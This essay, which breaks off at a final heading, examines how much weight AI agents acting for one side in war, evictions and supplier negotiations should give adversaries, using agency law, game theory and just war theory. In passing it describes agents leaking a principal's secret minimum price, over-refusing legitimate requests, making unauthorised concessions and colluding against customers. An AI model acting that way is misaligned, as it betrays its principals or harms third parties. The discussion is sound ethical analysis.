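# How much weight an AI system working for one side should give to its adversaries' interests

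## The parties and what "weight" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now act for one side in conflicts between people. Armed forces use them to plan strikes, parties to legal disputes use them to draft claims and letters, and companies let them bargain with other companies. In each case, someone on the other side can lose because the system works well. Whoever builds or deploys the system therefore has to decide how much weight it should give to that person's losses. Soldiers, lawyers and negotiators have long faced the same question, and their professions have rules about it.

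US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran during the first 24 hours of the war that began on February 28, 2026, with help from Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, computer vision marks possible targets on video feeds, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the assets that could strike a given target. Anthropic's language model Claude supplied the platform's text functions. Accounts differ on how close Claude came to ranking the targets themselves. The Decoder, a news site, relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets and ordered them by importance. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes Claude as helping planners decide on targets and priorities, while Defense One's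 *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) holds that it made no targeting recommendations and only connected other modules. Pentagon policy leaves the final selection to people, but the ranking still affects who comes under fire first, whichever component produces it.

A landlord who wants to evict a tenant can type "eviction notice" into ChatGPT and get a notice to quit, the formal demand that starts the process. According to MassLandlords' *Using AI Rental Forms Can Lead To Longer Evictions*, landlords now do this regularly, and the drafts often lack wording the law requires.

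The third case is commercial. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart lets an AI system negotiate replenishment terms with suppliers of frequently purchased, low-margin goods, and no employee approves the result. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert still signs off on the final agreement. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), such AI negotiators handle more supplier deals than any human team could, and the terms are binding.

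### What a language-model agent is

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, and then train further to answer requests. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It reads the material so far, takes an action, such as searching a database or emailing a supplier, receives the result, and repeats these steps until the task ends or someone stops it.

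Two levers shape how an agent treats the people it deals with. The quicker one is the system prompt, standing instructions that the deploying company places ahead of any message from a user or an outsider. It can specify whom the agent represents, how much it may spend and what it must keep secret. The other side normally doesn't see it. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call the system prompt the "sole lever" for a customer who can reach a model only through its maker's interface.

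Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, changes the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the score for a purchasing agent counts only the buyer's savings, training will favour whatever saves the buyer money, including savings that ruin a supplier. The score also only approximates what the designers want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats the gap between the two as one of three axes along which a system can go wrong. An ordinary trained model has no labelled setting for how much suppliers matter, so an observer has to infer that weight from the model's choices.

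### Principals, adversaries and bystanders

The principal is the person or body that the AI system acts for and takes instructions from. An adversary is a party whose aims conflict with the principal's in the matter at hand. A counterparty is an adversary in a negotiation, where a deal may still benefit both sides. A bystander is someone who takes no part in the conflict but may be harmed by it.

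| Case | Principal | Adversary | Possible bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets | US forces | Iranian forces | Civilians in Iran |
| Drafting a notice to quit | The landlord | The tenant | The tenant's children |
| Bargaining over supply terms | The retailer | The supplier, as counterparty | The supplier's workers |

Principal and adversary are roles in a particular matter, and parties can swap them. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London tenant who used an AI model to draft his challenge to a rent increase of £17.92 a month. The tribunal instead ordered the landlord to cut the rent by about $279 a month. The tenant was the principal in this case, and the landlord was the adversary.

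Civilians on the enemy's side are bystanders, though calling a whole country "the enemy" can obscure this. In the Iran war, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, but a fence cut it off at some point between 2013 and 2016. Defense One reports that US military intelligence apparently missed the change, and the school became a target. The pupils shared a nationality with the forces the United States was fighting, but they were not adversaries because they had no part in the conflict. Military planners already make this distinction when they keep "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools alongside their target lists. Minab also shows that a system can harm bystanders without undervaluing them, since giving civilians more weight does little to protect them if a database lists them as soldiers.

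Identifying the principal can be harder than it looks. Anthropic names three kinds for Claude: the company itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Their interests can conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose system prompt steers customers toward certain sellers even when a lower price is available elsewhere. The shopper types the requests, but the agent works at least partly for the platform. LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly, to include people whom a system merely affects. The narrower usage has the advantage of distinguishing the people a system serves from those it may harm on their behalf.

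### Obeying, caring and predicting

An AI system could be said to "give weight" to an adversary if it follows the adversary's instructions, counts the adversary's interests as worth something in themselves, or predicts the adversary's reactions to get a better result for its principal. The question of how much the system should care about the other side is only about how much the adversary's interests should count in themselves.

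Following instructions is mostly a matter of loyalty. Li and Shi describe an agent selling a used car for an owner who asks $15,000, would accept $12,000 and wants that minimum kept secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent tells him, out of a habit of helping whoever is speaking. An agent could care about the buyer enough to warn him of a dangerous fault in the brakes and still refuse to disclose the minimum. Li and Shi also test for over-refusal, where an agent declines a legitimate request from its principal out of misplaced caution. An agent that refuses to summarise the owner's own notes for her fails her without helping the buyer.

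Prediction is harder to tell from concern because both can produce the same behaviour. PYMNTS reports on research, led from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, and opponents routinely walked away from an agent instructed to disregard fairness and aim only to win. One strong performer, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport first and then use what it learned by listening to claim value for its own side. Its counterparts came away satisfied, but an agent can follow that strategy while valuing their satisfaction only as a means to a better deal. Language models also help military analysts interpret an adversary's intent, according to CSIS. In that setting, it is clearer that prediction doesn't imply sympathy.

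Kind words are weak evidence for the same reason. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) describes a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000 in rent. Her landlord's AI assistant emailed her that she could pay at the end of the month, and it also said it was sorry about the hole in her bathroom ceiling. Days later she received an eviction notice, and the leasing office reportedly called the extension a mistake. The apology does not settle whether the assistant's choices gave her interests any weight. A better test is how an agent acts when the other party cannot react. If it still spares a supplier a needless loss when the supplier will never find out, retaliate or trade with the principal again, its restraint is hard to explain as strategy.

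### The interest weight

The interest weight, written *w*, is how much a unit of loss to the adversary counts in the system's choices against a unit of gain to the principal. Among the acts open to it, the system picks the one with the highest value of

u(principal) + *w* × u(adversary)

where *u* stands for how much better or worse off the act leaves each party, on a common scale, compared with doing nothing.

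With *w* = 1, the system counts a loss to the adversary exactly as much as a loss to its principal. With *w* = 0, it is indifferent to the adversary, so it will neither go out of its way to hurt them nor give up anything to spare them. With values in between, it favours its principal but will pass up a small gain for the principal to avoid a large harm to the adversary. A negative *w* represents spite. For example, at *w* = −0.1 the system would sacrifice 1 unit of its principal's good to inflict a loss of 11 on the adversary, because −1 + 1.1 is above zero.

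Suppose the principal gains 10 from an act and the adversary loses 30. The act's score is 10 − 30*w*, and doing nothing scores 0. The act scores 10 at *w* = 0 and 4 at *w* = 0.2, so the system goes ahead. At *w* = 0.5 it scores −5, so the system holds back. In general, the system acts only if *w* is below the principal's gain divided by the adversary's loss, which here is one third. A modest weight therefore rules out acts that do a lot of damage for little benefit but permits most ordinary competition. Where one side gains what the other loses, as with a disputed $100, the system presses the claim at any *w* below 1, while at *w* = 1 it is fully impartial and has no reason to press the claim or drop it.

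In a negotiation, both sides can gain. Say one deal is worth 10 to the buyer and 2 to the supplier, and another is worth 9 to the buyer and 8 to the supplier. A system working for the buyer that gives the supplier's interests no weight picks the first deal. If it gives them any weight above one sixth, it picks the second, which is worth 1 less to the buyer and 6 more to the supplier.

The formula needs a common scale for both sides' interests. The choice of scale matters because $100 usually means more to a tenant in arrears than to the company that owns the building, so a system with *w* = 1 in dollars would give the tenant's welfare less weight than the company's. For a military strike, there may be no agreed scale. Bystanders need their own term and weight, and that weight may well be higher than the adversary's. A principal may also have selfish reasons to look after the other side, as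 when a retailer needs its supplier to stay in business. Those reasons belong inside u(principal), and *w* measures only the concern that remains after they are counted.

### Why a weight is different from a limit

Whatever the weight, a large enough gain to the principal can justify any finite loss to the adversary. With *w* = 0.5, the act that costs the adversary 30 is unacceptable if the principal gains 10 but acceptable if the principal gains 16. Even with *w* = 1, a gain of 31 is enough.

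Two other kinds of rule apply however much the principal stands to gain. Minimum protections forbid certain harms to an adversary or bystander. Limits on means restrict how the system may pursue the principal's aim, whatever the outcome, for example by banning lying. Both rule out acts before the system compares the remaining options. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies mainly on judgement but keeps "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours. Anthropic reasons that bright lines make a model more predictable and easier to test, but fit badly in situations nobody foresaw.

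Weights and limits prevent different actions. Only a limit on means stops a purchasing agent from telling a lie that leaves the supplier no worse off, because any positive weight would allow it. A rule against lying does not stop an agent from using truthful arguments to push a small supplier into bankruptcy, so preventing that requires a weight or a minimum protection. A very high weight is also a poor substitute for a limit. At *w* = 1,000, the system would forgo a gain of 10 to spare the adversary a loss of just over 0.01, which would make it useless for bargaining, and it would still harm the adversary for a large enough gain.

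Risk poses a particular difficulty for limits. Almost any strike carries some chance of killing a civilian, so a limit that ruled out any such chance would forbid almost every strike. Whoever writes the limit has to specify how likely or foreseeable the harm must be before it applies.

### Partial and impartial alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to act in line with human intentions or values, but this definition doesn't specify whose. LaCroix argues that a system can be aligned only relative to some principal, and that the same model can be well aligned for one group and badly aligned for another. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

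A closely related distinction applies to conflicts. Partial alignment means building a system to put its principal's interests ahead of other people's, so *w* is below 1 but need not be 0. Impartial alignment means building a system to count everyone's interests equally, whoever gives the instructions, so the adversary and every bystander have a weight of 1. This distinction only loosely matches the one between direct and social alignment, because an operator's goals may be generous, which would make a directly aligned system generous too, and because people sometimes have goals that go against their own interests.

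An adversary can be safer facing a partial system than an impartial one. An impartial system with no minimum protections would impose the loss of 30 on an adversary if others stood to gain 31, whereas a partial system with a firm rule against that harm would refuse however much others stood to gain.

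## Whether an agent may favour its own side

People who pay for an agent usually expect it to favour them. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may favour one side and, if so, on what grounds. Their arguments concern human beings, who have families and lives of their own, so a designer has to check whether each one also applies to an AI system.

### The case for counting everyone equally

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought it evident that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being should aim at good in general, "not merely at a particular part of it". William Godwin had argued from similar premises in 1793 that if a fire trapped both Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings improved thousands of readers, and a chambermaid, he would save the archbishop, even if the chambermaid were his own mother. He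 asked what "magic" there was in the pronoun "my" that could overturn what justice requires. Both passages appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002).

On this view, an AI system should not give someone's interests extra weight because that person is its client. A system drafting for a landlord should count the tenant's losses in full (*w* = 1). It should also give full weight to bystanders, as Godwin did to Fénelon's readers.

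Few utilitarians want people to reason impartially all day. According to Jeske's *Consequentialism and Partiality* (2020), Mill and Sidgwick defended rules of thumb that favour some people over others as a good strategy for producing the most value. R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) develops the idea into a two-level theory. In daily life, people follow simple rules, such as looking after their own children. When they have time to reflect, they choose those rules by asking how each one affects everyone, with equal interests counting equally. They keep a rule that favours some people only if people in general do better with it than without it.

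A rule that AI agents should be loyal might be justified, because an agent usually knows far more about its principal's aims than about the other side's, and if the other side has an agent too, each side has someone looking after it. But either condition can fail. A retailer's agent may hold detailed data on a supplier's finances, and a tenant may face a landlord's agent alone. Hare also imagined an "archangel" with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses", who could work out the best act every time and would not need simple rules. The closer AI systems come to that description, the less human ignorance and bias can justify giving them rules that favour one side. But their principals would still need to predict what they will do, which is a separate reason to keep the rules simple.

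### The case for favouring one's own side

Thomas Nagel accepts that everyone's good matters equally from the point of view of the universe. He doubts that this viewpoint should settle what each person does, because each person also has their own life to live. His doubt seems to fit ordinary morality, under which people have special obligations to friends, relatives, colleagues, fellow citizens and anyone to whom they have made a promise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* explains. Ordinary morality also permits some partiality, such as spending an evening consoling a heartbroken friend even though strangers have worse troubles.

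Stroud (2010), in *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency*, asks where such permissions come from. Samuel Scheffler had proposed that each person may assign "a certain proportionately greater weight to his own interests". For example, a person who may count their own interests five times as heavily as other people's has an interest weight of *w* = 0.2. Stroud objects that Scheffler's formula protects only self-interest and leaves out friends and students. A fixed list of relatives and compatriots would let a man favour a sister he cares nothing about over needier strangers. Protecting whatever a person cares about would permit too much, since Jerry, a rabid fan of the Boston Red Sox, could then give benefits to the team ahead of people in urgent need.

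Her own answer is that people may give extra weight to their projects, the things they intend to bring about themselves. Only agents can be subject to moral demands, and agents necessarily devote time and energy to some aims rather than others that are just as good. A morality that left no room for this would in effect require them to stop being agents. Partiality to friends and students fits this account because such partiality consists largely of doing things with them.

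The argument is a good reason to think that *w* may be below 1, but it doesn't show how far below. It doesn't support setting *w* to 0, because a person can put their own project first and still owe something to the people it harms.

### What an AI system can borrow from its principal

Lange's *The Ethics of Partiality* defines partiality as special concern for oneself and for people with whom one has a special personal relationship. An AI purchasing agent that serves a retailer in the morning and a manufacturer in the afternoon has no such relationship with either, and it has no family or country. If it may favour the retailer, that is because the retailer may favour itself and can act through an agent.

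Stroud's account easily explains this in ordinary cases. Letting a flat is the landlord's project, and writing to the tenant is part of it whether the landlord, a secretary or ChatGPT drafts the letter. But she measures commitment to a project roughly by time and energy rather than by strength of desire, and an AI agent can pursue an aim for weeks after its principal has typed one sentence. If Jerry tells an agent to promote the Red Sox and then forgets about it, he is still closer to a fan than to a participant. When pursuing an aim takes the principal almost no time or energy, an agent's work on it is weak evidence of a project that deserves protection.

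Some of the reasons people have for favouring their own side do not apply to an AI agent acting for them. The philosopher James Griffin argues that people's natural partiality limits what they can bring themselves to do, and that moral norms are "cut to fit agents like us". A mother who lies to the police to protect her son may deserve some leniency for this reason, but an AI system acting for her does not, because its designers decide how strongly it favours anyone.

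A principal also cannot pass on a permission they do not have. Judges, umpires and members of hiring committees must be impartial in those roles. A housing officer who must treat applicants evenly does not gain the right to favour some of them by handing the ranking to software. Similarly, *AI Agents and the Law* notes that a principal's authority never overrides the law.

Self-defence is a harder case, because the victim has a stake in surviving that nobody else shares. *Permissible rescue killings* argues that this stake helps to justify both the victim's right to obtain help and the rescuer's right to give it. If this is correct, a permission that rests on something personal can still extend to a helper. But the helper may have a less harmful option than the victim has. Suppose a householder can stop an intruder only by injuring him, while an automated security system could lock an inner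 door. The householder may injure the intruder, but the system may not, because it can stop him without injury. The designer therefore has to ask what the principal could justify doing if they had the agent's knowledge and abilities.

A promise to the principal can make favouring them obligatory, not just permissible. Any such promise comes from the company that supplies the agent, which may promise a lot or a little. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* describes three relationships that the lawyer Diana Stern distinguishes. The supplier can accept a fiduciary's duty to put the user first, agree to specific duties as a contractor, or provide a tool and leave all the risk with the user. A supplier that has disclaimed every duty can hardly cite a promise as its reason for favouring the user. A promise between supplier and user also cannot cancel what either of them owes to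 a third person.

Finally, a principal who is allowed to favour their own side doesn't have to. A retailer can tell its agent to leave suppliers a decent margin, and the agent should then do so. If the agent insisted on *w* = 0 anyway, it would be treating the retailer's permission to favour itself as a duty.

### The duty of loyalty in agency law

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, requires an agent who acts for another person, the principal, "to act loyally for the principal's benefit" in everything connected with the relationship. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) explains that this duty bars an agent from profiting personally from the principal's transactions, supporting an adverse party in them, competing with the principal or helping a competitor, or using the principal's property or secrets for anyone else. For example, an agent who has $10,000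 to buy a batch of goods and finds it for $9,000 may not bill the principal for the full amount and keep the difference.

These rules mostly protect principals from their own agents. They also forbid an agent from changing sides, for example by secretly telling a buyer the lowest price the agent's own client would accept. They do not make the other side's losses irrelevant.

The duty has limits that protect outsiders. Agents have to follow only lawful instructions, and according to an English treatise that Kolt cites, they are expected to be honest with third parties as well as with the principal. An agent who conceals that there is a principal becomes a party to the contract and may have to perform it. The law protects third parties because, as Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they could never rely on an agent if principals could keep the profitable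 contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones. Principals would then lose the benefit of having an agent. Limits on loyalty therefore serve principals as a group, even when a particular principal would rather be free of them.

The law also requires an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants when its instructions leave a gap. Few retailers would want to bankrupt a small supplier to save $10, so an agent that assumes *w* = 0 in every such gap will sometimes misread its principal. In these cases, serving the principal well includes some concern for the counterparty.

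Loyalty is harder to enforce in an AI system than in a human agent. Courts make disloyal human agents return money, forfeit pay or compensate the principal, but Desai and Riedl point out that software neither consents to the relationship nor fears a penalty. The developer therefore has to build in both the loyalty and its limits, and someone has to check the result.

### The objection to single-minded loyalty

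In 1996, the English judge Lord Justice Millett said that a principal can expect "single-minded loyalty" from a fiduciary. Kolt thinks that current AI agents fall short of this, at least towards their users, because profit-making companies build them, and that users therefore need the protection of a duty of loyalty. Later in the same article, though, Kolt argues that developers should aim for agents that promote a wider range of interests and values, rather than for single-minded loyalty.

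The main reason to limit an agent's loyalty is that it can harm people outside the relationship. An agent that runs an online shop faithfully for its owner might charge some customers unfairly high prices or stock products that do great environmental damage. An agent constrained only by loyalty would also suit criminals. Many human agents already answer to several people at once. A trustee, for instance, may have to treat all the beneficiaries of a trust impartially. Kolt leaves open whose interests an AI agent should serve and how it should settle conflicts between them.

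Desai and Riedl reply that this gap is the problem. Theories of business that require managers to serve every stakeholder handle trade-offs poorly, and can become "paralytic" if they do not specify whose preference comes first. They add that developers already train models to be harmless as well as helpful, so current practice is less single-minded than Kolt suggests.

A related worry is that nobody could rely on an agent that weighed strangers' interests as it saw fit. In Li and Shi's example, an owner is selling a used car. If her agent may give the buyer more weight whenever he seems to deserve it, she cannot know what price it will hold out for. Buyers would soon learn to plead hardship, and the most persuasive would get the best deals. Discretion would also make disloyalty harder to detect. Consumer Reports imagines a man whose agent recommends a dishwasher because its maker pays the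 highest commission. If agents were free to serve other people's interests, the agent's supplier could always say that the agent had chosen that model for the sake of the workers who built it.

This reply is strong against open-ended discretion but much weaker against concern that follows a known rule. The car seller can plan around an agent that never lies about the brakes and otherwise holds out for her price. She can also plan around an agent that gives the buyer's losses a fixed, published weight, if she knows how it measures them. Kolt's examples of harm to outsiders show that some concern is necessary, and the user's need to rely on the agent is a reason to settle the form of that concern in advance. Neither point conflicts with strict loyalty to the user over the company that built the agent.

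### One model on both sides

Kolt raises the possibility that one company will run both the AI agent negotiating a price for a customer and the AI agent selling the product. This has no close parallel among human agents. A human negotiator who acted for both buyer and seller would have an obvious conflict of interest. Two copies of a model can have separate instructions and keep separate secrets, but they share whatever attitude to adversaries the developer has trained into the model.

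John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know which place in it they would occupy. A developer whose model serves both sides actually has to choose a rule without knowing which side any given user will be on. It could justify some concern for adversaries by telling each user that the same rule will protect them when they are on the other side. This argument works well for companies that buy in one deal and sell in the next, but badly for tenants, who are seldom landlords themselves.

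An error in *w* is also more serious in a shared model than in a single person. A model that slightly undervalues tenants may do so in all of a thousand cases, whereas a thousand human agents who misjudge how much tenants matter will err in different directions.

### When one side has the stronger agent

Brian Barry and Brad Hooker have argued that rules allowing people to be partial can themselves be impartially justified. On this view, people may look after their own because a fair judge would let everyone do so. Lawyers' one-sided role in an adversary system is usually defended in the same way. A fair judge would be less willing to accept a rule of loyalty if one side regularly had the better agent. Richer parties can pay for stronger models, more computing time and better data, and if agents on both sides are strictly loyal, those advantages directly affect the outcome. Experiments on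 negotiating agents are needed to show how large the effect is in practice.

It doesn't follow that AI agents should be impartial. If a rule required AI systems to count both sides equally, a rich party could go back to human lawyers and negotiators, who would still be partial. Only people who could afford nothing else would be left with an impartial agent. AI may also narrow some gaps between parties while it widens others. The London tenant who got his rent cut with an AI model's help had probably never had such a cheap advocate, and he needed one that was on his side.

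Minimum protections address this problem better than requiring every system to give more weight (*w*) to its adversary's interests. For example, a rule against misleading an opponent who has no lawyer or agent restrains the landlord's system when the tenant is unrepresented, but barely restricts the tenant's system. Raising *w* for every system would weaken both, including the one the tenant depends on as the weaker party.

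### One-sided and mutual concern

The effect of an agent's concern for the other side also depends on whether the other side's agent shows any. The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory, makes this precise. Suppose two companies are in a dispute and each has an AI agent, which can cooperate by disclosing its company's records or defect by hiding the awkward ones. If both disclose, the companies settle quickly. If only one discloses, the other wins heavily. If both hide records, they face a long and expensive fight. In each cell, company A's gain comes first.

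| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent with *w* = 0 defects whatever the other does, because 5 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. Two such agents leave their companies with 1 each, although both could have had 3.

An agent might instead score each outcome as its own company's gain plus *w* times the other company's gain. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 + 3*w* and defecting scores 5, so cooperating is better if *w* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating scores 5*w* and defecting scores 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better if *w* is above 1/4.

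| A's weight | B's weight | Result | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | Only A cooperates | 0 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Only A cooperates | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | One cooperates, the other defects | 0 or 5 | 5 or 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |

An indifferent opponent can take advantage of an agent that puts a weight of just over 1/4 on its opponent's interests, but the agent needs a weight above 2/3 before it will cooperate with a cooperator. Two agents with *w* = 0.5, between these thresholds, each prefer to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. One therefore cooperates while the other defects, and which one cooperates may depend on who commits first.

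One-sided concern can be worthwhile from an impartial point of view. When the agent with *w* = 0.7 meets the indifferent one, the two companies get 5 between them instead of the 2 they would get if both agents defected. But company A loses 1 while company B gains 4, so company A has no reason to keep using such an agent. Suppose that each company can choose an agent with a weight of 0.7 or 0. This choice is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the original. If its rival has chosen 0.7, a company gets 3 by choosing 0.7 and 5 by choosing 0. If its rival has chosen 0, it gets 0 by choosing 0.7 and 1 by choosing 0. Both companies therefore choose indifferent agents and get 1 each.

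With incentives like these, appeals to individual customers are therefore unlikely to produce mutual concern. A rule that binds both sides could, and so could a developer that supplies both agents and sets the weight for each. Kolt cites work by Anwar and colleagues, who argue that aligning agents one at a time does not secure good results when they interact. The two indifferent agents are a simple example, because each acts as its company wants and yet each company gets 2 less than it could have.

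Repeated dealings can sometimes sustain cooperation even if neither agent gives any weight to the other side's interests (*w* = 0). Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that the two companies will meet again. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *p*) on average, while defecting at once is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), so cooperation does at least as well if *p* is 1/2 or more. This requires that each agent can find out what the other did, and it doesn't protect people who deal with the company only once, as many consumers and litigants do.

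Research on cooperative AI looks for ways that agents with different principals can reach results that are good for all of them. AI agents may have a way to do this that human agents lack. If each agent could verify the other's model and instructions, it could show concern only for agents that would do the same in return. Knowing the name of the other agent's model would not be enough, because a hidden system prompt may instruct that model to show no concern.

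Cooperation between adversaries can also harm third parties. If the two companies are rival sellers and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, their customers pay for the companies' payoffs of 3 each. Agents that gave weight to each other's companies and none to the customers would be running a cartel. Such collusion is one of the problems Kolt wants policymakers to address.

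## What just war theory says is owed to enemies

Soldiers may kill their adversaries, unlike lawyers or negotiators, but just war theory, the main Western tradition of thought about the morality of war, still gives some weight to an enemy's losses. The tradition includes early modern advice to Christian princes on when they could justly fight, according to The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* (2016), and the Geneva and Hague conventions later adopted parts of it. The theory has one set of conditions for going to war, such as a just cause, and another for how to fight. An AI system that ranks targets or plans raids mostly faces the second set, because its principal has already decided to go to war.

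### Distinction, necessity and proportionality

The principle of distinction, also called discrimination, forbids attacks aimed at civilians. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, points out that it can forbid even the tactic with the best outcome. Suppose that bombing a residential district would kill 5,000 people and frighten the enemy into a surrender that saved 8,000. A system that gave every civilian full weight would bomb the district, but distinction forbids the bombing regardless of how many lives it would save.

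The principle covers only what attackers aim at, so a commander may still hit a munitions factory knowing that people nearby will die. The usual justification is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending a death, as an end or a means, is worse than foreseeing it as a side effect. The New Atlantis' *Proportionality in Warfare* quotes the ethicist Paul Ramsey, who held that nobody may work out how many babies to murder for good consequences, but that one "may and must calculate the prudent number" who will die as a side effect.

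It is not obvious what it means for software to aim at something, but a workable test of whether it aims at civilians is whether its plan would fail if they all escaped in time. The attack on the factory could still succeed, but the bombing of the district would then fail because it works by killing and frightening them.

The principle of necessity forbids harm that serves no military purpose. It protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* treats it as a comparison between a tactic and its less harmful alternatives. Suppose an army can disable a radar station equally well by bombing it, which kills ten operators, or by cutting its power, which kills nobody. If the army gives the operators' lives any weight at all, it should cut the power. If cutting the power fails slightly more often, necessity alone gives no clear answer, and someone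 has to decide how much risk to accept to spare the ten operators.

Proportionality forbids attacks whose side effects on civilians are excessive compared with the good the attacks do. It is the closest of these principles to a weight, but Hurka argues that different rules determine which goods and which harms count. A good counts in favour of an attack only if it is part of the war's just aims or reduces the losses involved in achieving them. Lifting the world out of a recession wouldn't help to justify a war, although causing a recession would count against it. Testing a new weapon doesn't help to justify a strike either. In the formula for the interest weight, *u*(principal) therefore cannot include everything the principal wants. If a strike would also produce useful training data for the targeting system, the system must leave that benefit out.

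Some writers hold that when fighters hide among civilians, their side is responsible for the resulting deaths, so the attacker may give those deaths less weight. Hurka rejects the extreme version, on which another party's wrongful choice removes the attacker's responsibility altogether. Resistance to a just war is always wrongful, so that version would make the attacker responsible for none of the harm, and proportionality would forbid nothing. Hurka finds some discount plausible for people who volunteer as shields, but leaves open whether there should be one for people used as shields against their will. The designer of an AI system has to settle that question, because the system will give these deaths some weight. A discount for involuntary shields would make their lives count for less because of something the enemy did to them.

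| Principle | Whom it protects | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Civilians, as targets | A limit: no military gain justifies aiming at them |
| Necessity | Soldiers and civilians | A comparison: of two equally useful attacks, choose the less harmful |
| Proportionality | Civilians, as victims of side effects | A weight: the harm must not be excessive for the good achieved |

Most writers think none of these principles limits how many enemy soldiers an attack may kill, as long as the attack serves a military purpose.

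### Whether soldiers on both sides have equal rights

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) began the contemporary debate. Lazar (2017) describes it as an attempt to vindicate existing legal and customary norms. Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whichever side has the just cause, because each threatens the other. A soldier may have had few options, but he has let himself become "a dangerous man", so others may defend themselves against him. Political leaders are responsible for the war itself, while soldiers are responsible for how they fight. Walzer therefore commends the German general Erwin Rommel, who fought for an unjust cause but disregarded Hitler's order to kill captured commandos.

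Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) rejects this equality. In McMahan's view, a person's liability to harm depends on what they are responsible for. A soldier who helps an aggressor threatens people wrongfully and so loses the right not to be attacked, while a soldier who resists the aggressor has done nothing to lose that right. Most people think about self-defence this way outside war. If a guard draws a gun to stop a bank robber, the robber cannot excuse shooting the guard by saying that the guard was dangerous.

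Lang (2011), in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, accepts McMahan's argument that soldiers with an unjust cause are not justified in fighting, but argues that they may still have an excuse. Lang imagines a man who works for a company that retrieves stolen goods. The man knows that, through mistakes or corruption, the company sometimes sends its staff on what are really robberies. If he joins a robbery honestly believing it is a retrieval, he has no justification, but it is less clear that he has no excuse. Conscientious soldiers who trust an imperfect state are in a similar position.

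Lang's argument is useful for deciding whom to blame. It is less useful to a designer, who chooses in advance what a system will do, because an excuse does not make the defenders' lives count for less.

### Surrender, capture and the value of a soldier's life

Both accounts protect soldiers who surrender. In Walzer's account, a prisoner from either side no longer poses a threat and has agreed to stop fighting in return for decent treatment in captivity. In McMahan's, killing a prisoner from the unjust side would no longer avert any wrong, so he is no longer liable to be killed. A prisoner from the just side never lost his rights, and even capturing him wrongs him. A targeting system can therefore have the same rule about surrender under either theory.

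The theories differ more over enemies who have not surrendered but could be captured. Walzer discusses the poet Robert Graves, who as a soldier in the First World War saw a German bathing and did not want to shoot a naked man. Graves handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German. Walzer takes such reluctance seriously but does not think soldiers have a duty to spare an enemy who is bathing or asleep. McMahan holds that enemies are liable only to harm that is necessary to avert the threat, so if soldiers can capture an enemy at little extra risk, killing him is hard to justify even when he fights for an unjust cause. A coerced conscript also has a stronger claim to restraint than an eager volunteer, because he is less responsible.

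Hurka considers how many enemy soldiers an army may kill to save one of its own. He finds almost no upper limit, just as a person may kill any number of attackers if that is the only way to survive. If there is a limit, he thinks it is very high, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000. A limit of 1,000 would correspond to *w* = 0.001. Even this tiny weight can affect a decision. Suppose a system can bomb 30 sleeping soldiers or help to capture them unharmed, which adds 0.02 expected deaths on its own side. The 30 enemy deaths count as 30 × 0.001 = 0.03 deaths on its own side, which is more than 0.02, so capture is better. If there were only ten sleeping soldiers, their deaths would count as 0.01, and bombing would be better.

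Hurka sets aside whether innocent conscripts deserve more protection. His comparison with self-defence is much less convincing for conscripts than for willing aggressors, and it fails for soldiers who are resisting an unjust attack. On McMahan's view, the aggressor's army may not kill even one of these defenders to save its own troops, whatever the value of *w*.

### Hostility toward a person and trust after a war

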